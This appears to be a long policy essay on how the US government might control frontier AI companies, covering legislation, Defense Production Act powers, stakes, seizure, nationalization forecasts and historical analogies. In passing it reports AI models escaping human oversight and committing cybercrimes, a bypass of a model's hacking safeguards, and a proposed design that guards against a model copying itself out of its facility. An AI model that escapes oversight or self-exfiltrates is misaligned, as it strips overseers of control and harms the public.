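Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before the company's own staff could use them. Its sponsors,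 two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft by early December.

The SAFE AI Act also goes further than the other bills by regulating research. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs they use to develop them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, though it still couldn't tell a company what to invent. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt models, but most of the act wouldn't take effect for 18 months. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

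During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), a draft bill that the company circulated to lawmakers in the autumn would arguably have made it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a power that officials would find harder to use, because it had lost its best product for 18 days over an unexplained letter.

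### Priority under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets officials compel a company to act, rather than only block its releases. Officials can give a defence contract a priority rating, which obliges the company to accept the order and fill it before unrated ones. The rating also passes down to the company's suppliers. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, most of them routine. Wilfully refusing one is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government pays for what it orders, and a company that complies has legal protection against customers whose orders it had to delay.

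The act also lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, a power called allocation. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide steel, copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. The government has rarely used it since the Cold War, though in 2020 it stopped companies from exporting masks and gloves needed in the pandemic. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Most of the act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

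No administration is known to have used a priority order to obtain a frontier model. Pete Hegseth came closest in February 2026, when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits.

### Could the act make a company train or alter a model?

The government would have its strongest case if it ordered a model the company already sells. For example, it could require the company to serve the Pentagon's requests before commercial customers' requests when computing power is short.

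Hegseth's demand was harder to fit into the act. Under the regulations, a supplier may reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were part of its regular terms. The Pentagon could have answered that "terms of sale" usually means price and payment, not a buyer's promise about how to use a product. The limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could have complied without changing any code.

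An order to retrain a model to refuse less often would be legally weaker, because the company could say that it doesn't supply such a product. Government lawyers would reply that the act also covers services, which it defines broadly enough to include work on developing critical technology. They could also point to Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil, since a company that has already made a military version of its model would struggle to argue that it never does such work. Its earlier contracts may therefore make the company easier to compel. The company might also claim a First Amendment right to decide what its model writes, which courts have not yet tested in this setting.

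The act is least suited to making a company train an entirely new frontier model. Officials can reject shells that don't meet a specification, but nobody can write an exact specification for abilities that no model has yet shown. A reluctant company could therefore do mediocre work without anyone being able to prove it. The act also exempts employment contracts, so officials can't use it to order individual researchers to work on the model, and those who object can resign.

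### Could the government take the computing power?

Officials could in theory end private frontier training by taking the chips, without ordering anyone to train anything. Suppose a training run needs 100 days on a full cluster and its speed is proportional to the number of chips. If a priority order takes a tenth of the chips, the run will last 111 days. Losing half would extend it to 200 days, and losing nine-tenths to 1,000. A company that lost half its chips would probably launch its model after competitors had overtaken it.

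A large military need could justify the smaller order. In a war, thousands of analysts and software agents might suddenly need far more capacity to run models, and a cloud company would have to serve them first. An order for nearly all the country's AI chips would be much harder to defend, because the armed forces would have to show a use for them. The president could argue that stopping dangerous training is a defence purpose. The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, but a court might well doubt that Congress meant a purchasing law to be used to shut down an industry.

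Money is another limit, because Congress would have to provide it. Renting a million chips at an assumed $3 an hour would cost about $26 billion a year, more than 2 percent of the defence budget. The government could therefore use the act to delay private training for months on military grounds alone, but ending private training would probably take either a new law or judges willing to defer to the president in a crisis.

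### Shares and seizure

In August 2025 the US government converted about $9 billion in promised grants into a stake of roughly 10% in Intel. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. According to RUSI, Trump and other officials have also favoured taking stakes in AI companies, though it gives no details of any plan. Intel needed the grants, whereas leading AI companies can raise money from private investors, so the government would have to offer them something else, such as contracts, land or electricity.

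A small share can also carry more power than a large one. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, Trump demanded a single "golden share" as a condition of approval, which gives the president a veto over certain plant closures and over moving the company's headquarters. The government could make this demand because national security law lets it block foreign takeovers, but that power would not apply to an AI company that stayed American-owned.

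Some legislators have raised the possibility of full nationalization. A discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The idea also appears in a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Officials would have to present the option to Congress, but Congress would need to pass another law before the government could take over a company.

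The Supreme Court has ruled against a president who acted without such a law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers stayed in place and ran the mills for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this without authority from Congress. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had considered seizure as a way to settle strikes in 1947 and rejected it.

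A president who seized an AI laboratory on his own authority would face a similar problem. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A section of the 1948 draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. That section covers orders for "articles or materials" for the armed forces, a phrase that fits physical goods such as artillery shells better than access to an AI model.

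If Congress authorised a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners fair value, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading AI company. Companies have less protection when the government takes something they only rent. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a steel buyer after the government requisitioned its supplier's output. An AI company that rented chips from a cloud provider might likewise get nothing if a defence order ruined its training run.

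### Military demand or fear of the models?

The control argument can explain these powers only where officials sought them because the armed forces needed AI. Many had other causes.

| Power used or proposed | What prompted it | Role of military demand |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule, 2023 | Biological, cyber and other risks | Small, though it used a defence law |
| Early access, June 2026 | Models' hacking ability | Partial, because the NSA sets the threshold |
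| Fable 5 restriction, June 2026 | A bypass of safeguards against hacking | Small |
| Ban on suppliers altering military systems, June 2026 | Fear that a supplier could disable them | Decisive |
| Threat to use the DPA, February 2026 | Anthropic's limits on military use | Decisive |
| Audit accord, September 2026 | Concern about AI safety | Small |
| Bills to block or slow models, 2026 | Loss of control and cyberattacks | Small |
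| Equity stakes | Industrial policy | Unclear |

The ban on altering military systems is the clearest result of military demand. It comes from the June memorandum on AI in national security, in which the White House told agencies to adopt AI faster to meet "surging demand". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* notes that the memorandum replaced a 2024 Biden directive. A memorandum to agencies can't bind a private company directly, so officials have to write the ban into contracts, and a company that sells nothing to the military can ignore it.

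Fear of the models explains the powers that come closest to controlling what companies develop and release. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards. The letter, ARI (2026), cites incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and does not mention the needs of the armed forces. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities address that kind of concern, and military leaders who want the best possible model have little reason to ask for them.

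The Fable 5 restriction even hurt some military users. While it was in force, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the version best suited to their work. Officials who cared only about supplying the armed forces would have had good reason to keep the model running.

Still, the two causes are hard to separate for hacking, because the NSA wants the same ability that officials fear criminals will get. Up to 30 days of exclusive access to a new model could help the agency warn American companies about flaws in their software, or exploit the same flaws abroad before anyone fixes them. If the NSA came to rely on that head start, it would probably resist losing it, even if concern about criminals faded.

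Military officials can also use powers that others created out of fear. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth treated the Fable 5 restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Michael's threat went further, because it would turn a tool that Commerce had used against a suspected security flaw into a general penalty for companies that refuse to cooperate.

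## Does dependence on a supplier lead the state to take control of it?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon replaced its product over seven months but left the company's ownership and research alone. Several writers have predicted that the US government will go much further and take control of the country's AI companies. They disagree about how and why it would do so, so the same event can support one forecast and count against another.

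### Three forecasts

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might keep their owners. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government.

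Aschenbrenner expects the state to take control because he thinks superintelligence would make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that officials would never leave such a weapon to a chief executive. He also doubts that private companies could protect their models from Chinese spies, or slow down for safety while competing with one another. These reasons have little to do with the military's use of chatbots on classified networks. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, to change minds in Washington. The government would then act suddenly after years of neglect, as it did in March 2020, when Congress responded to the pandemic by approving spending of more than a tenth of GDP.

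Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions have held up. He expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $105 billion in August. He also expected frightening demonstrations of AI, and these came when Mythos found flaws in classified systems and AI agents escaped human oversight. But officials responded with tests, a temporary export restriction and voluntary commitments, and the labs went on competing. Aschenbrenner also thought that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs might set off a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserted in 2025 that such spies had almost certainly penetrated all of the labs, and no project followed. His deadline is still two years away, but the kinds of events he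 expected to lead to a takeover have so far led to much weaker measures.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke replied to Aschenbrenner in *Soft Nationalization*, also in 2024. They doubted that the government could absorb an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers, especially when companies such as Google had built their wider business around their AI labs. They expected officials to combine smaller measures as new worries arose, and to nationalize the companies only as a last resort. The possible measures they list range from reports on large training runs to government-appointed directors and executives, as at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Between these are government liaisons stationed in the labs, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

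Cheng and Katzke's forecast of soft nationalization describes 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's forecast does. Officials used whichever power was available, and nobody proposed to merge the labs. But Cheng and Katzke's forecast was easier to get right, because almost any new rule counts as a step towards soft nationalization. It would be more informative if it included a prediction of where the steps will stop.

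The Cairo Review's 2026 essay gives military dependence a larger role and describes a sequence in which the government first learns what AI companies are doing through reports and model tests. It then requires permission for some activities, including large training runs and risky releases. After that it becomes involved in the companies' operations, with secret development work, priority access to chips and power, and company reliance on defence contracts. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis strikes.

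Military use can evidently expand a great deal without the controls that are supposed to precede it. Claude was on classified networks about a year and a half before the June 2026 order created a channel for early access to new models, and Congress still hasn't given any agency the power to approve training runs. Even the assured access and override rights that the essay predicts would still let the company choose its research.

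### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most official proposal for a state project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The details were closer to ordinary procurement than to the secret government laboratories the name suggests. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would have remained private. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders.

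Congress has not created the proposed programme. In 2025 it ordered a committee to plan for AGI, which is a far smaller step. The comparison to the Manhattan Project has been more popular than the proposal itself. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes what a truly centralised project would need, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what AI systems were allowed to do. Research teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from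 a set list. Separate staff would audit the managers and estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A geopolitics division would monitor rival projects and prepare for theft of model weights, threats of attack, and attempts by insiders to seize power.

For emergencies, she proposes a channel modelled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Someone who noticed a model trying to copy itself outside the facility would need to reach the project's leaders at least that fast.

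The US government now sees some models before launch, but in this design it would decide whether anyone may train the next one. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up the race if they can't build AGI safely. That option may be the hardest feature to preserve, because Congress would probably have funded the project to beat China, and the leaders would have to tell Congress that they had stopped.

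### Four earlier cases

Governments have depended on private technology before, and the results have varied.

| | Who owned it | Who directed it | What was secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–1946 | The government | The army, through contractors | Almost everything, including the purpose |
| Military aircraft, since the 1940s | Private shareholders | The armed forces set requirements and companies design to them | Particular aircraft and their parts |
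| Railways, 1917–1920 | Private shareholders | A federal agency | Very little |
| Public-key cryptography, since the 1970s | Universities and companies | Independent researchers | The government's own work, but not the outsiders' |

**The atomic bomb** project began slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that such a weapon might be possible, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 research grant, as Situational Awareness recounts. The full effort started in December 1941, and the army took charge in 1942. It built and owned the sites but hired others to run them. The University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people. Most of them didn't know what they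 were making, and neither did Vice President Truman or most of Congress.

When the Manhattan Project began, there was no bomb industry for the government to take over. The government was the only customer, and it feared that Germany would get the weapon first. The physicists who understood the problem worked mainly in universities, and many joined willingly. After the war, Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials and the plants that made them, but contractors still run the weapons laboratories. An AGI project that followed this pattern would build its own data centres and hire existing companies to operate them, without buying the companies.

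Military aircraft makers are a better example of dependence. The armed forces could not have fought the Second World War without them, and Boeing's B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. The government paid for most of the new aircraft factories. It seized a few plants briefly, including one in California where the army broke a strike in June 1941 and left within weeks. But the companies stayed private after the war, and Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

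The Pentagon acquired a great deal of control over military aircraft. It writes the requirements, pays for development and inspects the work, and the government decides which foreign countries may buy them. When budgets fell after the Cold War, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told company heads at a 1993 dinner, later nicknamed the "Last Supper", that the Pentagon could not keep them all in business. Mergers then reduced its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to 5. The Pentagon now depends heavily on each of them. They also depend on the Pentagon, and Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government. When Lockheed came close to bankruptcy in 1971, Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to keep it going and left it in private hands.

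**The railways** are the clearest American case of the state taking control of suppliers its forces already needed. After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, freight for the army and the Allies jammed the eastern ports. Loaded cars stood waiting for ships while other regions ran short of cars. The private railway companies tried to coordinate through a joint committee, but antitrust law and their own rivalries hindered them. Government agencies made matters worse by marking so much freight as a priority that the label became useless. In December President Wilson took possession of the railways under a law Congress had passed the year before.

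The railway owners kept their shares, and Congress promised them a rent based on their average income over the previous three years. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran a new agency that pooled freight cars, changed routes, raised wages and ordered standard locomotives. Most managers and workers kept their jobs. The government lost more than $1 billion on the arrangement. Railway unions wanted it to keep control permanently, but Congress returned the lines to their owners in March 1920.

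**Public-key cryptography** lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, and it protects much of the internet. Researchers at a British intelligence agency discovered it in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea independently in 1976, and three MIT researchers devised a practical method, RSA, a year later. A National Security Agency employee warned the academics' professional society that publication might break arms-export law. In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, then lifted both after protests. The government restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000, which slowed its spread but did not stop it.

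These researchers' case shows how hard it is to take control of knowledge that outsiders already have. It can't show what dependence leads to, because the US government did not depend on the researchers. RSA fits on a page, and anyone with a computer could try it, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which officials can easily find. But once a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them much as they copied RSA.

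### What decided the outcome

The four cases show that heavy dependence on a supplier can end in very different ways. The armed forces relied on aircraft makers for far longer than they had relied on the railways in 1917, yet never took over the aircraft industry. With only four cases, chosen because they resemble AI, we can't estimate how often states take over their suppliers.

The number of customers explains part of the difference. The Pentagon can direct the development of a bomber with its budget alone because hardly anyone else in the country buys bombers, but it has little influence over airliners. The railways had millions of customers, and Wilson took control anyway. Civilian demand gave him a further reason to intervene, because delays left factories and homes without coal. A large civilian business therefore weakens the state's influence as a customer but does not protect the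 supplier once the state is willing to use force.

The railways also had many owners, but one company's line could not replace another's. A load crossing the country ran over several companies' tracks, and a blockage on one line held up the rest. AI models are closer to being substitutes, since the Pentagon could move work from Claude to ChatGPT.

The government took full direction in two cases, both during a world war. In 1917 the suppliers had failed to deliver an essential service, nobody could replace them in time, and officials believed they could run it better. In 2026 the Pentagon had other AI suppliers and could wait several months. During a war over Taiwan, seven months might be far too long, especially if a supplier refused to help or several failed at once.

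Who held the knowledge also mattered. Wilson could take over the railways because the tracks could not move and the staff had few other places to do the same work. The cryptographers, however, could publish their work, and the atomic scientists had to be persuaded. AI resembles both cases because researchers can leave, but chips and power stations stay where they are. Officials can also reassign chips and power stations without knowing how to train a model. If the government ever took over part of the AI industry as Wilson did the railways, it would probably begin with computing power.

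Much of the case for a takeover rests on comparing AI to the atomic bomb, which is a poor guide to military technology in general. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that every army depends on electricity, steel and computing, and that the US government remained a customer for all three. The government needs to keep only the last few steps of production secret to protect a stealth bomber. A general AI model might likewise become militarily valuable only when combined with secret data and tools, which governments already know how to guard. This argument is weaker for hacking, because hackers could misuse Mythos without secret data or tools.

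Gibbons objects that the nuclear analogy obscures how AI does harm. A president who orders a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas an AI company releases a model to the public, and other people may then misuse it. If much of the danger comes from release, a government can reduce it by controlling releases, without running the research itself. Gibbons does accept that nuclear weapons show the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. But that is a weak argument for moving control of AI from a chief executive to the White House, because the US president already has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and some members of Congress want to limit that authority.

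### Commercial money

AI companies earn so much from ordinary customers that they hardly need the military's money. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its 2025 Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over an announced two-year term, or at most $100 million a year on average. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company's head of public-sector sales told a court that it expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). That $150 million is about 0.2 percent of the October revenue rate and less than 2 percent of the $9 billion rate at the end of 2025.

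OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract had the same ceiling. Parekh (2026) estimates in the industry newsletter *AI* that the company's revenue was running at about $70 billion a year in November. The Pentagon cannot direct either company's research by threatening to withdraw contracts this small.

The Pentagon has more influence through the companies' other customers. The Standard reports that Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. Its share prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the prospectus. Companies disclose remote risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. Despite the blacklisting, Anthropic's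 revenue rate grew about ninefold between the end of 2025 and October 2026.

Commercial success also makes the companies expensive to buy. Parekh values Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, together nearly two and a half times the annual defence budget. But a government can take control of companies without buying them, as Wilson did when he took charge of the railways and paid rent. Nor does it need to own shares to decide who may use a model or when a company may release it. The Fable 5 restriction stopped the sale of Anthropic's best model for 18 days at no cost to the Treasury.

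A state can control a company without buying it, which is the best answer to most arguments that nationalization is impractical. Questions about compensation, shareholders and antitrust law make a purchase difficult. The Cairo Review expects them to keep the US approach indirect, most likely through a system like the one for defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. A state can block a release or demand access from outside, but directing day-to-day research requires people inside the company who know what to ask for and can tell whether they are getting it.

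Commercial failure could also lead the government to take control of a supplier. Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects half of that to fall due by the end of 2030. That half comes to roughly $108 billion a year, more than the company now earns, so it has to keep growing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company has $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so no rescue is close. If growth did stop, officials might guarantee its debts, as Congress did for Lockheed. jhallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, expects the government to ask for board seats and more classified work in return. The government would then gain control because the company depended on it.

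### Competitors and free models

A buyer with several suppliers can drop a difficult one instead of taking it over. But competition protects a company less when the government makes the same demand of the whole industry, as it did when it demanded "all lawful uses". Officials could introduce override rights or clearances across the industry in the same way, one contract at a time, without taking over any company.

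jhallard thinks that the government will prefer companies that are both capable and compliant, and that it may try to create one. It could choose a willing company that has fallen behind and give it chips, contracts and faster permits. But a company with guaranteed state support has less reason to keep improving, so the favourite might fall further behind. Alternatively, several companies might compete to please officials. They would then put effort into what officials can measure, such as audits and benchmark scores, at the expense of research that officials can't easily judge. Defence procurement has long had this problem.

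Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an army another way to avoid depending on a supplier, because no supplier can withdraw or alter them after delivery. Aschenbrenner expected open models to trail the frontier by a couple of years, but by December 2026 the best one was only about three months behind, a gap that hardly matters for summarising documents or sorting images.

Open-weight models reduce the need to control AI companies mostly in areas where that need was already weak. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and the Pentagon would be reluctant to trust a military system to it. A short delay also matters far more in hacking than in office work. Open models make control less useful too, because other countries can turn to them. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington can delay or restrict American models without explanation, foreign governments and companies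 will find Chinese open models more attractive.

### Staff who can leave

The state could win every legal battle for control of an AI company and still weaken the company if its researchers left. jhallard argues that a frontier lab relies on knowledge its researchers have never written down, and that much of the work consists of judgement and luck. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the company's mission than about another million dollars.

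He imagines the government forcing a company to retrain a model so it no longer refuses military requests. The company complies, but the work takes twice as long because people stop working late and begin documenting everything to protect themselves. A few senior safety researchers resign. Managers spend months reorganising their teams, investors worry that the government will take more, and customers notice that the products are falling behind. By the time officials have full control, the best models are made elsewhere.

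A public fight with the president in 2026 did not drive away Anthropic's customers or investors, so the financial part of this scenario looks too pessimistic. The part about staff remains untested, because the government never forced Anthropic to build anything. Meta's experience gives it some support by suggesting that money alone doesn't recreate a good research team. The company hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each, but jhallard wrote in early 2026 that it still had not rejoined the top American labs.

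Researchers might also behave differently in a national emergency. Many physicists who disliked secrecy and military discipline went to Los Alamos because they feared a German bomb. After a devastating attack on the United States, some AI researchers who would resist the Pentagon today might volunteer to work for it.

Automation could weaken the staff's position more permanently. AI companies are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. According to jhallard, a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people falls apart under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would resemble a defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. The government could wait until the staff could no longer obstruct it. He considers this perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run, but it depends on how much human judgement the last stages of research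 still need, which he says nobody inside the labs knows.

### Should the public own AI companies?

Some people want the government to take over AI companies for reasons unrelated to military supply. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men should not control it while other people's jobs, freedom and lives are at stake. He attacks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he presents as permission to harm up to 50. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for an emergency power doesn't make smaller harms legal. But he has a point that a company should not set that threshold for itself.

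Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that if investors give up on the two companies, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. New models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, so the companies may never earn lasting profits. Nationalizing them after they fail would avoid the worst problem with compensation, because they would be cheap to buy. By late 2026 investors were valuing both companies at more than a trillion dollars, so the essay's condition was far from being met.

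Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Trump administration officials have also held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits, according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer rejects every version, from full ownership to small stakes. He expects officials to protect the companies they have invested in, executives to spend their time pleasing politicians, and new competitors to struggle. In his view, the United States leads in AI because entrepreneurs could experiment without permission, and it would lose that advantage by copying China's methods.

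He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airlines' routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter chose to reform the board, concluded that it served the airlines' interests so closely that Congress should abolish it. Because the airlines were private companies throughout, the example counts against a close partnership between AI companies and a protective regulator as much as against state ownership, and the partnership is the more likely danger.

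Thierer's evidence on small government stakes is more direct. The Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with similar power over an AI company could press it to change what its model says about the president. Private owners can also slant a model's answers, but a user who dislikes one company's model can switch to another. Switching would no longer protect users if the same government had influence over all the companies.

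Supporters of public ownership also have to explain which part of the government would be in charge. Anthropic could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons because it was separate from the Pentagon and could refuse to sign a contract. A nationalized lab would have no contract to negotiate. Congress could write the limits into law, but it could do that now, while the companies are private. Thierer offers taxes and general regulation as alternatives to ownership. These may be enough for economic worries, but they barely address the case of a government that fears an imminent and uncontrollable superintelligence.

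### The likeliest end state

The evidence best supports a future in which AI companies become regulated defence suppliers. They would stay private, test their models with the government, guarantee service to the armed forces and give the state priority in an emergency. Much of this already exists in contracts or voluntary agreements. The aircraft industry shows that this arrangement can last for generations, and the Pentagon's experience with Claude shows that officials can punish a company and obtain a substitute without running anything themselves. Officials' fear of the models also makes this outcome more likely, because most of the new powers they sought in 2026 concern testing and release.

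AI companies would still be unusual defence suppliers. Lockheed Martin builds what the government orders, while an AI company would earn nearly all its money from other customers and choose most of its research for commercial reasons. The government would have the most control over military versions of models and the release of dangerous ones, and the least over what the companies research next.

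A state-directed project is less likely but possible. It would probably take a major war or an AI disaster, together with a belief that the companies could not or would not do what the government needed. As happened with the railways, the state can take control within a year of a crisis beginning, without taking ownership. A takeover would be easier if one company pulled far ahead of the others, since the Pentagon would then have no substitute, or if automated research made the staff dispensable. Military dependence would make a takeover more tempting in these conditions, but nothing in the four histories suggests that dependence alone would be enough.

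A government-built frontier project has the least support, because the government would have to match the companies' research teams as well as their data centres. The closest existing effort is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. It uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to train AI for science, with private companies as partners. The Manhattan Project built the bomb from nothing because nobody was selling one, whereas a government that wants a frontier model today can buy it.

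## Could a rival tell a military AI programme from a bid for superintelligence?

An American AI company that becomes a defence supplier will keep training frontier models, and foreign intelligence services will have to judge what those models are for. Under MAIM, the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, a rival state would use that judgement to decide whether to sabotage a project or leave it alone. The regime works only if states can tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones in time to act.

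### A project that announces itself

The US Manhattan Project that Hendrycks and colleagues argued against was an openly declared one. If a government told Congress it was racing for superintelligence, then gathered researchers and chips at a remote site, Beijing would learn of the project too. Satellites could find the site and missiles could reach it. China's leaders would expect either American dominance or an AI that nobody controlled, and would gain nothing by waiting to see which. Hendrycks and colleagues think supporters of such a project assume that rivals will accept permanent inferiority, when sabotage is more likely.

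A declaration matters because it removes the rival's doubt about the project's purpose. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the proposal for general readers, also makes purpose the trigger, calling on Washington to warn that it will retaliate against destabilising projects, "especially those aiming for superintelligence". If a government doesn't state its aim, its rivals have to infer it from buildings, purchases and people.

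Washington has declared no such project. It has taken a series of smaller steps, including the 2025 contracts, the use of models on secret networks, military versions of chatbots and talks about training on classified data. Each step had an ordinary explanation. If such steps continued for five more years, until one company was training its best models in a guarded data centre with cleared staff, a rival could not say when the project had begun. The result might resemble the declared Manhattan Project in everything except the announcement, or it might be a large supplier of translation and targeting software.

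### Offence, defence and dual use

"Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the classic account of this kind of problem. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so that even weapons bought for defence provoke a response. Jervis thought its severity depended on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise one another by their choice of defensive arms, such as fortresses. An aggressor has to acquire offensive weapons before it attacks, which warns its neighbours, and governments can agree to limit only those weapons. Jervis considered the world most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and the two kinds of arms look the same.

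MAIM's picture of AI is close to that worst case, because whoever builds superintelligence first may be able to overwhelm everyone else. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other was holding back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so learning the other's intentions changes nothing. If the race is a trust dilemma, being able to recognise a harmless programme could decide whether it happens.

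Jervis compared one kind of weapon with another. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), moved the distinction to military and civilian uses of the same technology. They judge how easily an observer can tell the two apart by four features:

- the physical appearance of the technology
- whether military and civilian developers follow different paths to make it
- where and how its owners deploy it
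- how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other

A battleship does well on such a test because it looks nothing like a cargo ship. Many military drones do badly.

Their other variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration affects what an inspector might learn by accident. An inspector at a nuclear reactor finds out little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but one at a shipyard may see much of its navy. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and found that the two variables together largely explained which ones states had managed to limit.

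| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them |
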